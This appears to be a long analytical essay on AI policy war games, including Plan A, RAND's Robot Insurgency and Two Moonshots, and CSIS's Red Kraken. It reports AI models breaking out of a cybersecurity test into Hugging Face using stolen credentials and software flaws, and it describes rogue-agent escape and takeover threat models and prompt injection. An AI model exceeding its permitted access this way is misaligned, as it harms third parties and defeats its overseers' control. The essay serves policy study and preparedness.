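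Even an AI that obeys people perfectly can lead to a bad ending. The Win-Win Podcast interviewed Kokotajlo for *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025) and promised an explanation of why so many of the games end with one person taking over the world. Kokotajlo explained the reasoning at length in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, though he was discussing the real world rather than any particular game.

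Suppose a company automates its own research and ends up with a large number of superintelligent AIs that do exactly as they are told. The company has avoided a loss of control, but someone still has to give the orders, probably the chief executive. Competitors are only a few months behind, but AI is progressing so fast that their AIs are much weaker. Kokotajlo thinks the chief executive might then be able to manipulate the US government or take over the country.

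Having several leading companies offers less protection against concentrated power if they are all in the same country. Kokotajlo calls this "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all and leave a single person in charge. Courts and legislatures would find it hard to intervene, since they don't know how the AIs were trained or instructed. Kokotajlo gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly favours one candidate in an election.

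Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Optimal China. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it came to matter who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before it starts work.

The format probably makes this ending more common than it should be. When one player represents a company, nobody inside it can resign, leak a document or refuse to carry out an order. A real chief executive would need the cooperation of many people, at least until AI could replace them. But Kokotajlo's argument assumes only a large lead, obedient AIs and secrecy, so it doesn't depend on the games. Large leads and secrecy are already common in the industry.

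It also leads to a different view of nationalisation from that of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who favoured it as a way to get companies to cooperate. Kokotajlo worries about what the government would do after taking over the companies. Both can be right, because a takeover that stops companies from racing also removes some of the few organisations able to resist the president. The two groups agree more about the next step, an agreement between the United States and China with strong verification.

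### From the game to a policy proposal

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is another year-by-year scenario, but it is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The scenario has the same premise as the game that the humans won. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would. Other countries behave naturally, and try to thwart America when they have reason to. China agrees to the deal for much the same reason as in the game. It is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement, and it too worries about AI moving too fast.

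The story's turning point is the 2028 presidential election, when the candidates argue over five options. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare roughly as follows:

- *Plan D* is to race at full speed, which the authors consider the default.
- *Plan C* is to slow down by a few months for safety, while keeping a lead over China. That lead is currently about six months.
- *Plan B* is to slow down slightly and hold China back against its will. The mild version uses strict export controls, and the extreme versions use cyber sabotage or military strikes.
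- *Plan A* is a deal with China under which AI keeps advancing, but slowly and in the open.
- *Plan S* is a deal to shut it all down.

Plan A relies on control over AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. The two governments would direct all new chips to licensed data centres and track down existing chips. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Inspectors from both countries would then check what each data centre was doing.

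There would be two types of data centre. Those that serve customers would keep users' conversations private, but limits on the connections between chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. Those used for research and training would publish everything they did. This would make cheating easier to spot and let outside scientists look for safety problems. It would also help other companies and countries catch up, which the authors want because it makes a monopoly less likely.

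The governments would let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. They could extend the pause if this work took longer than expected. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries monitored it, with no world regulator.

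This is a centralised response, since one agreement binds every developer, but its purpose is to leave many companies in several countries with equally good AI, which is nearly the opposite of a single project. Whether the agreement prevents central control depends on the two governments that hold most of the power over it.

While writing, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either built a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology needed to verify a pause didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this would take one to two years. A government that seeks a treaty nine months before superintelligence, as in Optimal China, would be too late unless somebody had already started developing the technology.

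Kokotajlo calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny" and sees war games as a tougher version, because somebody at the table has the job of breaking the plan. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a Japanese war game before the battle, the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. Kokotajlo hopes policymakers will one day treat plans for superintelligence as seriously as armed forces treat battle plans. The easy win in the Plan A game falls well short of that standard, because the scenario put an unusually capable government in charge of carrying out the plan.

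The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to an interview summary that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, but that every alternative is worse.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, who supports the basic idea of slowing down, makes the most detailed criticism in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). Davidson points out that the plan slows software progress while letting the number of chips grow, so if the deal later collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

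The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Davidson, that ten times as much computing power makes the final run to superintelligence about five times faster. If computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, the run would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A run that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times faster for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the year would shrink to about six weeks in 2033 and about four days in 2040, which is still very little time for a government to react.

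Some readers think even this is too fast. One reply to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that research needs more than computing power. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't shorten the week. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of a single day, but not to doubt that a later race would be faster.

The authors had anticipated the problem and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had before it. The chips would have kill switches that both governments could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada.

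Davidson doubts that this would work. A government would have to detect cheating and destroy the data centres before the cheater could defend them or copy the AI elsewhere, and a delay of even a few days might be too long. Davidson worries most about whether the government would be willing to go through with it, as it would have to be. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation makes each side hold back. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheater, because it would expect to lose its own data centres next. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

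China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 under Plan A, it would have a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both sides destroyed everything built under the deal, that share would fall back to about a tenth. Punishing the United States for cheating would therefore return China to the weak position it had in Optimal China. China might still do it if its leaders were convinced that the alternative was an AI takeover, but Davidson notes that presidents change and that support for a pause may fade. As a remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but this could itself risk the loss of control over AI that the plan is designed to avoid.

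Davidson also proposes reversing the plan, by stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software can leak to secret projects, and that smaller, more efficient AIs may reason in ways that people can't read. But a government that starts this way can add chips later, while one that has already built them will be very reluctant to destroy them. This seems right to me as a matter of caution, and one of the people who worked on the scenario also favours heavily restricting the supply of computing power.

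Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China too much. Because the research is public and the chips are spread around, China would almost catch up. If the deal then failed, China could win the race and leave one dictator in charge of the world. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

Other critics object to the openness. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that publishing research would help somebody discover an AI efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then be useless. This reader wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any such discovery, and either could use it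 in secret. Secrecy would therefore limit how many people have the dangerous knowledge, but the two governments best able to cheat would still have it.

Séb Krier objected that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says the exact opposite is true. In reply to a separate critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the project describes its proposal as relatively structureless. Beyond open research and the ability to destroy data centres, countries would have to work out the rest case by case.

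The criticism that seems to have changed Kokotajlo's mind most is that the United States should regulate its own companies before seeking a deal with China. Doing so may be easier than reaching a deal, and would make one more likely. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare was possibly a mistake. Chinese progress also depends heavily on American progress, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Richard Ngo thinks that talking about a race at all reinforces a harmful story, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right. If American officials came to agree, they would have a reason to slow down even without a deal, and a cautious China would find it much easier to get them to sign one.

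## Washington faces a Chinese lead: RAND's Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

Any deal to slow AI down depends on American officials wanting one, even when they think China may reach AGI first. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario put six groups of players in that position. Some wanted to speed up American AI, while others would have given up some of their country's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

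### How RAND turns a discussion into findings

Two Moonshots has the same two-hour, two-turn format as Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of departments such as State, Defense and the Treasury discuss an issue before it goes to the president. They recommend a policy but never have to carry it out. Some groups in the series don't take on government roles and draw on their own experience instead.

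Girven puts the first 52 runs of the series at more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per game.

According to Smith and colleagues, RAND builds the games around crises because it expects AGI policy to develop through particular incidents that require a response. They argue that AGI could affect so much, in ways so hard to foresee, that the government probably won't be able to deal with it mainly by making policy in advance. RAND uses the games to find out what the government would lack in such an incident, while there is still time to prepare. RAND's view of how Washington makes policy is plausible, but the games are built on it and so can't test it. Unless the facilitator asks at the end what the government could have done earlier, players only deal with an emergency that has already begun.

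RAND's analysts sort the notes from each game under three headings. *Key issues* are the questions the players' decisions depended on. *Capabilities* are things the players wished the government had, and *playbooks* are plans they wished somebody had already written. One key issue in Two Moonshots was whether a company had really built AGI. A team of officials who could test the company's model within days would be a capability, and a playbook might set out who should talk to the company and what they may offer it.

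An unresolved issue suggests a subject for research or intelligence work, while a missing capability or playbook suggests something for the government to build or write now.

The notetakers also record needs that the players only implied, and the analysts who watched the games decide which issues mattered most. Some items on the final list may therefore reflect RAND's view more than the players'. Since nobody has to vote, the method is better at finding gaps in the government's preparations than at measuring support for a policy. A player who opposes the group's recommendation can still agree that the government needs better information.

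Smith and colleagues write that once RAND has enough runs of a scenario, it will look for trends to judge which policies are best. More runs would show more reliably what such players prefer, but a hundred groups can share the same mistake. In November 2026, Shenk, Girven and colleagues combined 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. They added recommendations to the usual issues, capabilities and playbooks, and described all of these as what the participants believed necessary, which is an accurate description of the results of the whole series.

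### Two Moonshots

The players in Two Moonshots start out fearing a Chinese lead. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learn that a leading American AI company may already be ahead. The company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

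Both turns depend on technical claims that the players can't check. China's 12-month target might be realistic or just a slogan, and a company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. Predd and colleagues report that the players thought it very important that the government be able to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad. This is probably the most dependable result of the exercise, because the government would need that understanding whatever it decided to do. It couldn't sensibly subsidise the company or negotiate with China about AGI without knowing whether either was close to building it.

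The players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they identified ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Only the data looks likely to help much within the scenario's 12 months, because a new power station or large data centre usually takes longer than that to build. But sharing classified data would also give Chinese spies another reason to break into the companies.

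The players' other recommendations depended on a few beliefs about AGI, including whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. If the loser could catch up in a few months, there would be little reason to take big risks to come first. The players wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Their own views affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but destabilize relations with China, making a crisis harder to contain.

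Another belief was about how much time was left, and it depended on what each player meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention two common approaches. Some people define AGI as a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others emphasise how quickly such a system could become superhuman. Players who took the first approach might expect the balance of power to shift over years, while those who took the second might expect to have only weeks. Two players could therefore accept the same briefing and still recommend very different things.

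RAND could have avoided this by giving everyone a definition. Leaving the term undefined makes the discussion messier but more realistic, since officials in a real meeting would probably bring their own definitions too. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a player who calls for drastic action and one who urges patience may just be defining the term differently.

Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures help other officials notice when a technical claim is wrong. If the company had exaggerated, the government could have provoked China for no reason. The players' two main concerns, speed and reliable information, therefore conflict unless the government has built up its technical expertise beforehand.

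The third belief was about the danger to humanity. Players who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to hold back Chinese AI or accelerate American AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for what Predd and colleagues call an "entente" with China, to protect humanity's long-term security.

A player could easily have both worries, that AGI brings a lasting advantage and that whoever builds it in a hurry may lose control of it. By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, this player should favour a deal. The second turn would be a good moment to offer one, because China would seem to be losing the race, as it was in the Plan A game. But Washington would first have to convince China that the company's claim was true, preferably without revealing how the system works. As in Robot Insurgency, nobody plays China, so the game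 would not test the offer.

### Support for the company, or control of it

In the second turn, a private firm says that it has built the most important technology in the world, and the players advise the president on national security. The summary by Predd and colleagues mentions no proposal to take over the company, and so no argument against one, even though the situation seems to invite such a proposal. Someone may still have suggested a takeover. A few paragraphs about six discussions could easily omit an idea that came up once and found little support, and the "more-aggressive response" that some players wanted might have included emergency powers over companies.

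The players did want a framework for relations between the government and the companies building advanced AI that would allow more collaboration as the technology became more powerful. Girven calls for such frameworks to be "scalable". The arrangement is closest to a public-private partnership. It doesn't settle who decides when to deploy a system, which was the most important question in Intelligence Rising, where American companies in such partnerships kept the final say.

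In this scenario the company asks the government for help, which gives officials an alternative to taking it over. They can offer money, electricity or data on condition that the company lets them test the system and improves its security. They would have less leverage over a company that needed nothing from them or kept its breakthrough secret. In Intelligence Rising, the company was a separate team with its own plans, and American government players often tried to nationalise it. The results of the two exercises may be compatible, since a government may prefer to partner with a company that cooperates but still try to take over one that resists.

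Two Moonshots is most useful for showing which beliefs lead people to favour a race and which lead them to favour a deal. Research could make some of those beliefs more accurate. For instance, evidence that a rival could copy a breakthrough within months would weaken the case for taking risks to be first. Predd and colleagues' summary describes tendencies with words such as "often", so it gives little idea of how many players were on each side.

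RAND has also run a scenario called Cyber Surprise. In October 2025, Girven listed it among the scenarios RAND would report on after Two Moonshots, and mentioned "cyber-shock" as a kind of crisis that players in the series had faced. He didn't describe its plot or what its players recommended, so his account adds nothing to the comparison between racing and making a deal.

### Members of Congress against an AI playing Beijing

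On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise about Chinese cyberattacks. Members of the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and on competition with China played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) says CSIS trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

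The players included the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). McCaul told the others that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI, a gap he didn't consider very long. The organisers then sent the reporters out so that the players could speak more freely, so CSIS's own account is the main source for what happened next.

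The game starts in the summer of 2027, when China holds a huge military exercise that effectively cuts off Taiwan. American officials can't tell whether China is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Chinese hackers also seem to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that the United States would need to send forces to the region. Defense One notes that US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

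Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, freight rail, airports, roads and the systems that track shipping. The other five involved newer weaknesses, many of them in AI systems:

- stolen login credentials
- misinformation
- false data from sensors
- software that plans the movement of goods
- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads

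A side won a target if it had placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The American team first spread its defences across both groups. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. In the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers, port terminals and the military. In the third move, the Americans again defended a wide range of targets, and Red Kraken attacked AI-based logistics software they had left undefended. It tried to corrupt the data that people and AI systems use to schedule cargo, so that the United States would make bad decisions about where to send supplies.

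CSIS concludes that China could use such attacks to delay an American deployment while keeping its intentions unclear. A delay of a few days may be enough if Washington is still working out whether a war has started.

The rules, however, make it very hard for the defenders to do well. CSIS doesn't give the number of tokens, but suppose that each side has 20 and the defenders put two on every target. An attacker who can see this needs five tokens to win each target, so it can win four. If the defenders instead put five tokens on each of the four most important targets, the attacker can still win the other six with 18. Red Kraken seems to have chosen its attacks after the Americans had placed their defences, so the gaps it found are weak evidence of how well the members of Congress played.

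The token rule also treats cyber defence as one budget that the government divides. But private companies own most of these networks and pay for much of their own security, and a port can improve its defences without taking money from a railway's.

The delays are more informative than the number of targets lost. If Beijing's aim is to gain time, the United States can frustrate it by getting the ports working again quickly, even if it can't keep the hackers out. Several of CSIS's recommendations would help. It wants companies with government contracts or grants to keep backups that nobody can alter, be able to restore an earlier version of an AI model, and have procedures for working by hand. It also wants Congress to give states, ports and transport authorities more money for cybersecurity, and to renew the law under which companies and the government share information about attacks.

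Almost all of this is a distributed response. For example, a port with good backups recovers faster whether or not the next port has them. But the exercise doesn't show that members of Congress prefer such measures to state control of AI companies or a treaty with China, because they never had to choose among the three. The exercise is about AI as a weapon and a weak point in a conflict over Taiwan, and nobody in the scenario is close to building AGI.

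When CSIS described the exercise, it also had in mind attacks by AI models acting without a government's orders. Earlier in July, OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. The models had found a way onto the internet and combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. In the game, however, every attack came from Beijing. Backups and manual procedures would help against either kind of attacker, but threats of retaliation would work only against a government.

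### An artificial opponent

Red Kraken gave the players an opponent that reacted to what they did, which the RAND exercises lack. CSIS thinks the agent made the game more realistic and demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The second claim goes too far. CSIS notes that the attacks on ports recalled Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has spent years gaining access to American infrastructure, and that the attacks on IT companies resembled the work of another group, Silk Typhoon. But CSIS had trained the agent on past Chinese operations, so the resemblance is unsurprising and doesn't show that the agent can predict what China's leaders would do in a crisis unlike any they have faced.

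CSIS also wants Congress to test bills against such agents while drafting them, and government agencies to play many more games with different warning times, sequences of attacks and levels of cooperation from companies. Most war games are weakened by their small number of runs, and an AI opponent could help because it is always available and can start each game from exactly the same position. Repeated games would be close to Bartels's alternative conditions type, though the human players would still differ from game to game. Any mistake in how the agent models China would also appear in every run. A bill that did well against Red Kraken a hundred times might therefore still fail against Beijing, so Congress would be wise to test it against human experts on China as well.

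## Washington faces an AI emergency: RAND's Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift

In Robot Insurgency, players have to respond to an attack before they learn that AI agents that nobody controls were responsible. The members of Congress who played against Red Kraken, by contrast, knew that Beijing was behind every attack. Viral Uplift, another scenario in RAND's series, is about a pandemic that begins with an accident. Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift both use the two-hour, two-turn format of Two Moonshots, but their players respond to harm that AI has already done rather than to a race to build it.

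### Who played Robot Insurgency

RAND held the four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025, and made small changes between them to sharpen the discussion. The table gives Smith and colleagues' breakdown of the players. "Principals" are the most senior officials, such as the former deputy secretaries who took part.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
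| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players took part as current or former officials. Run 4 consisted entirely of officials, while three-quarters of the players in run 3 were junior analysts. Points that came up in every run are more convincing because people with very different experience raised them. When a point came up in only one or two runs, readers can't tell whether officials or analysts raised it.

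RAND looked for the officials first in offices that worked on AI policy, then in agencies that AGI might affect, and then among people recommended by invitees or its own AI experts. The outside analysts came from universities and think tanks. RAND doesn't seem to have recruited anyone from an AI company, a power company or a robot manufacturer, although much of what the players wanted to do depended on such companies.

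The scenario combines cyberattacks that use AI with loss of control over AI, two risks that people often discuss separately. RAND put them together because a rogue AI would, at least at first, have to act through computer networks. Its early actions could therefore look like an ordinary attack by a hostile state.

### Three possible culprits

The briefing in the first turn includes an intelligence assessment that similar attacks have occurred around the world, but it doesn't identify the attacker. Every group debated who was most likely to be responsible, because the answer determined what they would recommend:

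- *China.* The players considered this an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- *Terrorists.* The United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- *A rogue AI.* The United States would need China's help very quickly, to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

According to Smith and colleagues, the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. It would be very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan and the South China Sea while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI.

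Only the first response conflicts with the other two. A coalition against terrorists that already included China could shift to fighting a rogue AI fairly easily. The players therefore mainly had to judge correctly whether to treat China as an enemy. If they wrongly blamed China, they would need help a week later from a country they had just threatened, but wrongly clearing it might lose them the time they needed to protect Taiwan.

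Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. That would help, but the government would still have to act before it had an answer. The best first steps would allow for both possibilities, for example by putting forces on alert without moving them and calling Beijing. The players' request for flexible ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis is consistent with this approach.

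To find the culprit behind an AI attack, the players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. If the agents had escaped by accident from a Chinese laboratory, China would be to blame, but it would also be the most useful partner because its engineers would know the most about the system. Threatening China wouldn't stop the agents and might make its engineers less willing to share what they knew. The owner may come forward, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but a government can't count on that.

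Players in every run also worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This is dangerous because the government would be most inclined to take drastic steps when it knew the least. The government might be able to reduce this uncertainty before it identified the attacker. If analysts can work out which weakness the attack used, they can find other systems with the same weakness and protect those first.

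### What players wanted whoever was responsible

Since the players couldn't be sure who the culprit was, they looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense in any case. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of the military's command and communications systems. They also wanted to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

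The players knew that these emergency measures would have large side effects on the economy and society. Isolating a data centre, for instance, cuts off everyone who relies on it, which may include hospitals and banks. The players asked for estimates of these effects, but nobody could provide them.

By the second turn, all the groups thought the attack might have damaged critical infrastructure beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for sectors such as finance, food and health care. Stronger defences and backups are distributed responses, while isolating data centres is more centralised because somebody needs the authority to order it.

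### Targeted shutdowns, and the doubts about them

To stop the attack on vehicles, robots and water systems, the players wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems and disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attacker reached it. Every group questioned whether the United States could turn everything off, and doing so could do more harm than the attack.

They quickly found they didn't know enough to do this. The government would need to know which systems are in use and which are most at risk, and be able to quickly reach the companies that make and operate them. The machines might also need shutdown switches and manual backups. For infrastructure, the players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but it wasn't detailed enough for them to decide what to unplug.

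This gap may partly reflect who played. Smith and colleagues say that players came from the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, but they don't mention Homeland Security. A real meeting would probably include somebody from that department who knew more about the country's infrastructure, though even that person might not know which robots a factory in Ohio had installed last year.

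The players had several doubts about targeted shutdowns. So many companies build networked products that the government might not be able to coordinate with them all, and some of the robots are made abroad. An attacker that already controls a machine may also be able to block the shutdown command. Some players therefore suggested building a physical off switch into each machine. Such a switch is harder to disable, but if somebody has to press it by hand, it is of little use for stopping thousands of moving vehicles.

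In two runs, players looked back at what the government could have done before the crisis and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Smith and colleagues don't spell out these concerns, but both are understandable. A switch that officials can operate remotely gives hackers another target, and a rogue AI that took control of it could shut down the country by itself. A government that can stop any car or turn off the equipment in any building could also use this power against protesters or political opponents. Kokotajlo's worry about nationalisation applies here too, because the power would still exist after the emergency.

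One way to reduce this danger would be to leave the switches with the companies and agree in advance on when to use them. The players thought shutdowns would require a partnership with industry. But a partnership is slower than a single government switch, and speed matters a great deal if an AI is spreading.

### Fighting an AI that doesn't communicate

In the second turn, the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this point, so they stressed preparing in advance. Because the script has the agents spread almost everywhere within a week, the players' pessimism is weak evidence of whether a government could contain a real incident.

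All four groups wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. A large enough pulse would also destroy much of the infrastructure they were trying to save. The players wanted to better understand how a rogue AI might think, partly to communicate with it, and some suggested writing rules of engagement for such an opponent.

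One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications as well. Every group had recommended working closely with companies, allies and civil society, but only this one is recorded as asking how they would talk to each other. A government that couldn't communicate would struggle to carry out almost anything else on the players' list. The fact that only one group raised the problem is a good reason to run the same scenario many times. It is also a reason not to rank ideas by how many groups mentioned them, because that mostly measures how obvious an idea is.

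Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that people would end up smashing equipment the country needed to get through the crisis. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need to communicate clearly with the public.

In every run, at least some players thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI. They wanted a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, so that the government could quickly develop and deploy better defences. Smith and colleagues mention no proposal to halt AI development or take over the AI companies, probably in large part because the agents had already escaped and neither step would bring them back. Many players also pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, so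 the government might need a partnership with the companies just to analyse the agents.

In the second turn, all the groups considered cooperation with China vital. They wanted a back channel, a private line of communication that officials on both sides would set up and get used to using before a crisis. A back channel is much less ambitious than the deal in Plan A, and two rivals could have one and still compete.

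Still, the players may have underestimated how hard the first call would be. China would be just as unsure who was responsible, and might reasonably suspect that the agents were an American weapon, since American companies build many of the most capable AI systems. Officials in Beijing would have to decide whether an American request to lock down Chinese networks was meant to help or was part of the attack.

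### Can anyone write a plan?

The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a detailed response plan ready before the crisis. A participant in a simulation run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, doubted that this was possible. The simulation took place in Washington on 8 April 2025 and began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The players then learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had built AGI. Some participants played American agencies and others foreign governments, including China's.

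The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) lists questions that the teams struggled with, such as how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but does not report what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all.

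Huang is probably right that no single plan could cover every case. But much of what RAND's players asked for, such as a way to isolate a data centre, a list of companies to call, and a line to Beijing, would be useful in many crises. A government can prepare these without predicting exactly what will happen.

RAND plans to test some of these ideas in future runs. Players may be able to trace the attack quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure, and RAND may give them draft plans to criticise. If groups that can identify the attacker still disagree about what to do, identifying the attacker matters less than the first four groups thought.

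### Viral Uplift: a virus designed with AI

In Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. The players in the ten runs were senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report that the players' recommendations depended on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A force multiplier would make existing weapons programmes faster or more effective, while a game changer might allow people to make weapons they couldn't make before. The players also disagreed about whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the particular governments and groups that might use them to make weapons.

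The two disagreements are probably connected. If AI mainly helps those who already have laboratories and trained staff, intelligence agencies can watch them, because there are relatively few. If it lets many more people make a dangerous virus, nobody can watch them all, and restricting the models looks more attractive.

Each approach has a serious weakness in this scenario. Restrictions are most effective before a capability spreads, but several groups are already trying to get it. No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Restrictions can also slow research on vaccines and drugs, and the players saw a conflict between security and scientific and commercial progress. Pursuing particular actors avoids much of this problem, but it only works against those the government knows about. The threat of retaliation may deter a government from using a weapon, but it does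 much less to prevent a careless laboratory from releasing one by accident. The players also had to consider how far they could go against another country's weapons programme before the confrontation escalated.

Developers can combine the two approaches by restricting what a model will do according to who is using it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a similar idea for data, in which only legitimate scientists would have access to the datasets most open to misuse. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic doesn't make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. Restricting access lets some researchers benefit while making misuse harder, but it helps less if another developer releases a comparable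 model to everyone.

### Why detection came first

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which means finding dangerous diseases quickly, for example by testing patients and wastewater. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work, and a way to monitor the spread of AI-enabled biological weapons.

In their summary, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues don't link the ranking to a particular argument, but there are good reasons for it. Early warning is useful whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, and whether the government restricts models or pursues particular actors. It would also help against a natural outbreak. Players who disagreed about nearly everything else could therefore support it.

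The first steps against a pandemic are also much the same whoever started it. Doctors have to identify the virus, treat the sick and slow its spread, while laboratories develop tests and vaccines. The players in Robot Insurgency thought they had to know who was responsible before choosing a response, but in Viral Uplift they could begin with public health and decide later whom to blame. They would still need to know where the virus came from before threatening anyone, and early samples could help with that too.

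The scenario may have helped put early warning at the top of the list, since people in the middle of a pandemic naturally wish they had heard about it sooner. A game set a year before the release might have produced more support for restricting models.

ThinkTankWeekly's short, secondhand summary of the exercises makes stronger claims than RAND's own key takeaways. According to the summary, the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities was "likely infeasible", and players consistently preferred to build resilience through vaccines and other medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies, and better detection. The summary also says the exercises pointed to a need for both restrictions on AI access and action against malicious actors, whereas RAND lists the choice between restricting models and pursuing actors as an open issue.

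Restrictions may still be worthwhile even if containment is impossible in the long run. Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by two years could give laboratories time to build a detection network and develop vaccines, but the delay is only valuable if governments use it for that work.

### How the response changed with the threat

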